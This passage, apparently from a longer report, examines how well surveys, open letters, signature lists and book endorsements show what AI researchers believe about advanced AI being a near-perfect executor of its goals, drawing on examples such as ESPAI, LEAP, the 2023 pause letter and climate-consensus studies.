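Researchers can report what they expect even if they are bad at predicting the future. The more serious problem is that some respondents may have had no expectation before they took the survey. Dietterich doubts that most people who answer such surveys do a careful analysis. The expected wait for HLMI also halved when the question format changed, which suggests that many respondents were forming their views as they answered. Probably few researchers have thought much about near-perfect execution, so their answers about it might be even less settled.

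### A vote share reported as a probability

Surveyors can misdescribe honest answers to a clear question. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI would outdo any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. When the institute published the first results in 2025, it said that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance, but the survey hadn't asked for that probability.

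Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the mismatch in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025). If a candidate is forecast to win 55 per cent of the vote, her chance of winning may be closer to 90 per cent than to 55. The pseudonymous writer titotal then worked through the consequences for LEAP.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if she turns out to be right about it, and 20 per cent to choose it even if progress is slower. Her average forecast of the panel's vote is

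0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 36 per cent

If she answered 36, the original report would have overstated her belief by 13 points. An expert who shared her view of the panel but answered 23 would give rapid progress only about a 4 per cent chance. The best answer also depends on the scoring. LEAP scores forecasts by their squared error, so the best answer is the average, 36. If it scored them by the size of the error without squaring it, the best answer would be 20, the most likely result.

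Few people are likely to do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The question and its three scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. Some panel members may have given their own probability of rapid progress, in which case the original report's description of their answers happens to be correct.

By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panel members to judge that progress best matches the rapid scenario. The team defended the question on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about how rapid progress has been, but they can count the panel's votes, so the institute can score each forecast. The team also pointed out that this was one of 18 questions and that the report's main findings rested on other evidence as well. titotal accepted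 both points but thought the survey should also have asked experts for their own opinion.

Even with correct wording, the result wouldn't have been evidence about near-perfect executors, because LEAP's scenarios count an ability as reliable if AI is about as dependable as a human professional. ESPAI uses the same modest standard for HLMI.

Headlines can also misstate survey results. Scientific American describes news stories from January 2024 reporting that researchers gave AI a 5 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. The ESPAI question also covered severe disempowerment, such as a future in which people survive but have lost control of their affairs. Grace acknowledges that respondents may have put little of that 5 per cent on extinction itself.

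### Using 2023 opinions in 2026

Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI estimated when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this within 27 years. In November 2026, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a Millennium Prize problem.

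One early success doesn't prove that the forecast was foolish. If an event has the same chance of happening each year, and a 50 per cent chance of happening within 27 years, its chance of happening within three years is

1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 0.07

An event with a 7 per cent chance is unusual but not astonishing. AI researchers also don't always predict that progress will come later than it does. Of the 18 milestones that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, respondents in 2023 gave later dates for 15 than respondents in 2016 had. But the proof shows that the 2023 forecasts are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

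The expected date for HLMI moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, and then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. A survey may therefore still reflect current opinion after six years or be out of date after one, and readers can't tell which from its results alone.

Slow publication makes this worse. Grace and colleagues released a preprint three months after the 2023 survey, but the journal version took two years. The UCL paper came out about 20 months after its survey. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that this survey predated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

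Support for slowing AI development may have grown. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35 per cent of ESPAI's respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The questions differ, and the respondents may too, so these differences could explain some or all of the rise, just as wording separates forecasts for HLMI from forecasts for the automation of all jobs.

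Nobody can safely update the old answers by guessing how later events changed researchers' minds. The share of ESPAI respondents who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023, even though their forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer, which might have been expected to worry them more. Opinions about near-perfect executors could be just as hard to guess. Three years of rapid progress may have convinced some researchers that AI will achieve whatever goal it has, while daily work with AI agents that still make strange mistakes may have convinced others that it won't.

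## From prominent voices to a whole community

Surveys of AI researchers are slow and cover other questions, so people who want to show that a view is common often list the famous researchers who seem to hold it. Their names are easy to find on open letters and book jackets. But such a list doesn't show what share of researchers hold the view, because it leaves out how many people could have signed.

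### Fifty signatures

Suppose there are 1,000 eminent AI researchers, and 50 of them sign a statement that advanced AI will be a near-perfect executor of its goals. If only people who agree with the statement sign it, then

signers = eminent researchers × share who agree × share of those who sign

If 5 per cent of 1,000 researchers agree with a statement and all of them sign it, it gets 50 signatures. If 60 per cent agree but only one in twelve of them signs, it also gets 50. A reader who sees only the list of signatures can't tell which of these is true. The uncertainty is even greater because some people sign statements they don't agree with.

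The people on such lists aren't a random selection either. Organisers look for well-known names because they attract attention, and journalists prefer people with strong opinions. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research in the sociology of technology which suggests that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step away. If this is true of AI, the people readiest to make bold public statements may not be the ones who know the systems best. O'Donovan and colleagues think their own survey supports this idea, but it mostly shows that researchers worry about different things, and they could disagree just as much if each of them were quite certain.

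One person can also appear many times. Stuart Russell advised on and signed the best-known open letter about AI, and he signed two later statements. An ESPAI question draws on his argument, and Field used his essay as a reading. Someone searching these documents for support could count Russell five times.

### What three open letters commit a signer to

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Fortune (2023), more than 1,100 people had signed it by the time it made the news, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies.

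The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) fits poorly with the expectation that advanced AI will execute its goals near-perfectly. The institute complained that the newest systems were ones nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It wanted developers to make AI more accurate, robust, aligned and loyal, and a near-perfect executor would already be accurate and robust. The letter raises the possibility that people will lose control of civilisation, but a researcher who expects AI to remain erratic could agree with all of it. Its footnotes cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's report alongside a paper that compares language models to parrots.

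Most signers had no influence on the wording. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signers saw it only when asked to sign. The institute acknowledged that some signers didn't fully agree with the letter, and that someone had maliciously added false names to the early list.

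Signers of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It had more than 350 signers on the day of release, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The names are more trustworthy than those on the early pause letter, because the organisers confirmed each one by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

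The sentence doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction. The comparison with pandemics doesn't imply that the danger comes from a machine pursuing a goal, since a virus has no goals and can still kill millions. A signer might be thinking of a terrorist with an obedient AI, a faulty warning system that starts a nuclear war, or Bostrom's paperclip maker. They might also think extinction is very unlikely but so terrible that even a 1 per cent chance makes it a priority.

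Not all the signers are AI researchers, either. The center classes about 20 of the 50 names at the top of the list as "other notable figures", including a congressman, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch of a third statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. Its signers call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably." The institute describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

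This statement comes closest to the near-perfect executor view because it is about extremely capable machines. But it covers only capability, and signers can support the ban as a precaution without expecting anyone to build such a machine. The institute's introduction mentions economic obsolescence, loss of freedom, national security and extinction. A signer who fears losing her freedom may be imagining a government with a perfectly obedient superintelligence, while one who fears extinction may be imagining a superintelligence that is disobedient or unreliable.

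Even the number of signatures is unclear. The 2025 statement's own page shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a separate petition, while the Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters gives 134,015, though the two figures may date from different times. For the pause letter, the same list gives 31,810, but two MIT students who studied its signers reported more than 50,000 within two months of publication. Even exact totals wouldn't show what share of AI researchers signed. The signers of the 2025 statement, for example, include eight Nobel laureates, the singer Kate Bush and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to the institute's newsletters.

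### Why people signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, emailed 143 early signers to ask why they had signed. Most were among the first signers with public email addresses, and the rest were connected with MIT. The students received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signers.

Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Several disagreed with the text. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another computer scientist, Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement from technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

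Most of the signers worried about false information, fraud, unemployment, and the growing power of a few companies, and didn't expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, blamed "just bad engineering", which is a complaint about machines that don't work properly. James Koppel was most worried about existential risk, but he argued that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful AI, so his support for a pause didn't depend on thinking extinction was likely.

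Andrew Barto came closest to describing a near-perfect executor. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. He said that a system will find something that optimises the objective its designers specified, but that they can't know in advance what it will find. Barto cited Wiener, who made the same point about literal pursuit. But Barto also worried about misinformation and careless engineering, so we can't infer even from his signature that literal pursuit was his reason for signing.

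The study has limits. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for a university course, only about a quarter of their emails led to a contribution, and early signers may differ from the tens of thousands who signed later. Participants also didn't have to say how well advanced AI would carry out its goals. But Struckman and Kupiec found several dissenting signers, enough to show that a signature on the letter doesn't reveal what the signer believes.

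### Rival lists and printed praise

People who reject warnings about AI have also collected signatures. Taylor (2023), in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*, reported on a letter from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, that said AI "is not an existential threat to humanity". More than 1,370 people signed it, about four times as many as had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement when it launched. The chief executive of BCS said the letter showed what "the tech community" believes, but the list of signers doesn't show what share of that community agreed either. He also said the signers expected AI to become a trusted co-pilot. A very good co-pilot would do what people ask with few errors, so some of them may expect something close to Barak's obedient machine.

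The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), is more informative about the leading laboratories because most of its signers work there. They see a real risk that AI progress will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". As with ESPAI's control question, this loss of control could happen because AI pursues the wrong goal very well or because it behaves unpredictably.

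The signers gave various reasons in their comments. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted it widely known that AI companies may need to coordinate. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, expected AI to exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence very soon, but didn't mention errors or coherence. Nolan also quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said they didn't want a pause.

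Unlike for the other letters, the share of eligible people who signed this one could in principle be calculated, because companies know how many people they employ. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list, counted 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. At a company with 5,000 employees, for example, 533 signers would be about 11 per cent of staff. That share would still reflect willingness to sign as well as opinion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and employees may find it easier to sign something their managers support.

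Endorsements on books are weaker evidence than signatures on letters. Publishers choose whom to ask for praise and which replies to print, so someone who found a book's argument wrong won't appear on its jacket. Endorsers also recommend a whole book, not any particular claim in it. Elon Musk and Bill Gates both recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but Musk said only that it was worth reading and that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Someone could believe both while accepting very little of Bostrom's account of how an artificial agent would behave.

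In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Its endorsers include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who is not an AI researcher. The security expert Bruce Schneier recommended it to both sceptics and believers, which suggests he was praising it as something to argue about.

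### Researchers misjudge their colleagues

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, tested how well researchers know which views are common in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, they asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements about the field, then asked them to guess what share of their colleagues would agree.

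| Statement, shortened | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems of current systems | 47% | 25% |
| The field focuses too much on scores in benchmark tests | 65% | 88% |
| Researchers should give higher priority to insights from related fields | 53% | 82% |
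| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 49% | 51% |

Respondents misjudged opinion on scaling the most. They thought it was almost evenly split, but fewer than one in five of them agreed with the pro-scaling view. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of ever-larger models had made the view seem more popular than it was. People who were "completely confident" in their guesses were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were "slightly confident".

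Some of these errors may reflect ignorance more than false beliefs. Respondents chose from five ranges, from 0–20 to 80–100 per cent, and Michael and colleagues used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. If people with no idea had picked ranges at random, their average guess would have been 50 per cent. The guesses of 47 and 53 per cent are close to that. So is the guess about whether models can understand language, which may seem accurate only because opinion on that question was evenly divided.

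The survey could also have mismeasured researchers' opinions. Its results cover 327 people, about 5 per cent of the researchers it was meant to represent, and probably overrepresent Americans and Twitter users. But for 47 per cent of the whole group to believe in scaling, about 49 per cent of those who didn't answer would have to believe in it, almost three times the share among respondents. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the respondents misjudged how common the belief is.

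In the "hot mess" dispute, Sohl-Dickstein and Jakub disagreed about what most researchers assume, and both relied on the kind of impression that Michael and colleagues tested. Michael and colleagues quote the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who wrote that the received wisdom in a field may reflect "what most people think most people think." If insiders can be wrong by 30 points, then when one guesses that half the field holds the near-perfect executor view, the true figure could be as low as 20 per cent or as high as 80 per cent.

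Well-known spokespeople can also make a field look split into two opposing camps. Michael and colleagues looked for opinions that tend to go together. The strongest pattern, which ran from enthusiasm for large models to doubts about them, accounted for only 11.7 per cent of the variation in answers. Someone who read one famous enthusiast and one famous sceptic would have a poor idea of what most NLP researchers think.

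### When a few specialists may be the better guide

Someone who wants to know what advanced AI will be like, rather than what researchers believe about it, may have good reason to prefer a few specialists to a poll, because a poll gives equal weight to people who have studied the question for years and people who have never considered it.

Whether a poll does worse depends on how people make their mistakes. Suppose there are three specialists, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least two of them are right is

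0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Now suppose that 1,001 other researchers each have only a 55 per cent chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent as well, the errors mostly cancel out and the majority will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time, which is more often than the specialists. But if all 1,001 took their opinion from the same lecture, they will be right or wrong together, and polling them is no better than asking one of them. The case for specialists is therefore strongest when everyone else shares the same misconception.

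This might be true of near-perfect execution. Few researchers have thought much about it, and many may have got their idea of advanced AI from the same films and news stories. But specialists can share mistakes too, because they build on one another's work, as Bostrom did on Omohundro's.

It is also hard to say who the specialists are. Safety researchers have spent the most time on goal-directed AI, engineers at the leading laboratories know the newest systems, and people who test AI agents know how those agents fail. None of these groups has a record of correct predictions about machines far more capable than today's.

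A survey of philosophers shows why specialists' opinions can be hard to interpret. In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers found that about 15 per cent of the philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards belief in God. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, the figure was about 72 per cent. These specialists know the arguments best, which might be a reason to trust them, but religious people are also more likely to choose the subject, so many of the specialists probably believed in God before they studied the arguments. The same doubt applies to people who enter AI safety because they already fear what AI will do.

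Specialists can be right about something that few people in their field believe. If only three people in a field of 1,000 expect advanced AI to be a near-perfect executor of its goals, then 0.3 per cent of the field holds that view, even if it is correct.

### How other fields measure agreement

Climate scientists have had to deal with misleading lists of names for decades. More than 31,000 Americans with degrees in science or related subjects signed the Global Warming Petition Project's statement that there was no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic warming. If ten million Americans had a suitable degree, only about 0.3 per cent of them signed. Most of the signers were not climate scientists.

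In 2013 John Cook and colleagues counted papers instead. They collected the abstracts (short summaries) of 11,944 papers on global warming or global climate change from 1991 to 2011, and volunteers judged whether each one accepted that people are causing the warming. About 32.6 per cent did, 0.7 per cent rejected it, 0.3 per cent expressed uncertainty and 66.4 per cent took no position. Among the papers that took a position, 97 per cent accepted human-caused warming. When Cook and colleagues asked authors to rate their own papers, about 1,200 did. They reported a position in many papers whose abstracts hadn't stated one, but the level of agreement was again 97 per cent.

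Critics objected to leaving out the two-thirds of abstracts that took no position. Cook and colleagues reasonably answered that scientists don't keep restating what their field considers settled. That answer wouldn't work for the idea of near-perfect executors, which most AI papers don't mention because it has nothing to do with their subject.

A similar count of AI papers would also need separate categories for those that predict a near-perfect executor and those that only assume one. Suppose that out of 1,000 papers, 25 predict near-perfect executors, 60 assume one for the sake of a proof or a test, 15 argue against the prediction, and 900 take no position. Support is 2.5 per cent of all the papers, or 63 per cent of those that make a forecast either way (25 out of 40). Counting assumptions as support raises it to 85 per cent of the papers that mention such a machine (85 out of 100), but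 this would treat Ruth's theorem as support for a view she rejects. To avoid such mistakes, the raters would also have to check their ratings with the authors, as Cook and colleagues did.

In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers ran the first PhilPapers survey to measure how philosophers' opinions are divided. They invited 1,972 philosophers at 99 leading departments to answer 30 questions, and 931 (47 per cent) replied. Respondents could accept a view or lean towards it. They could also say that a question was too unclear, that they didn't know enough about it, or that there was no fact of the matter. On free will, 59 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Compatibilism was therefore the majority view among respondents, but not a consensus.

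Options like these would suit a question about near-perfect execution, because many AI researchers may have no opinion about it. But Bourget and Chalmers could use terms such as "compatibilism" without defining them, since philosophers learn them as students. AI researchers have no equivalent vocabulary, and most of Field's respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". A survey would therefore have to define a near-perfect executor and check that people understood the definition. It would also need an agreed list of people to invite. Leading university departments cover much of academic philosophy, but a list of AI departments would leave out the companies that build the most advanced systems.

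The simplest method is to ask scientists whether science has put a single claim beyond reasonable doubt, as Peter Vickers and his colleagues did with the claim that a virus causes COVID-19. Rating one sentence takes seconds, which may help explain why a third of the scientists replied.

Asking researchers whether science has put a claim beyond reasonable doubt works for an established fact but not for a forecast. A researcher who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that advanced AI will be a near-perfect executor should answer no, as should one who thinks the chance is 1 per cent, so the result would look like almost unanimous rejection. The survey would have to ask what researchers expect. The view also combines four claims, so someone who expects AI to be capable, coherent and literal but prone to errors would disagree with the whole, as would someone who rejects all four. Surveyors could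 distinguish these two people by asking everyone about each claim separately, though the longer survey might get fewer replies.
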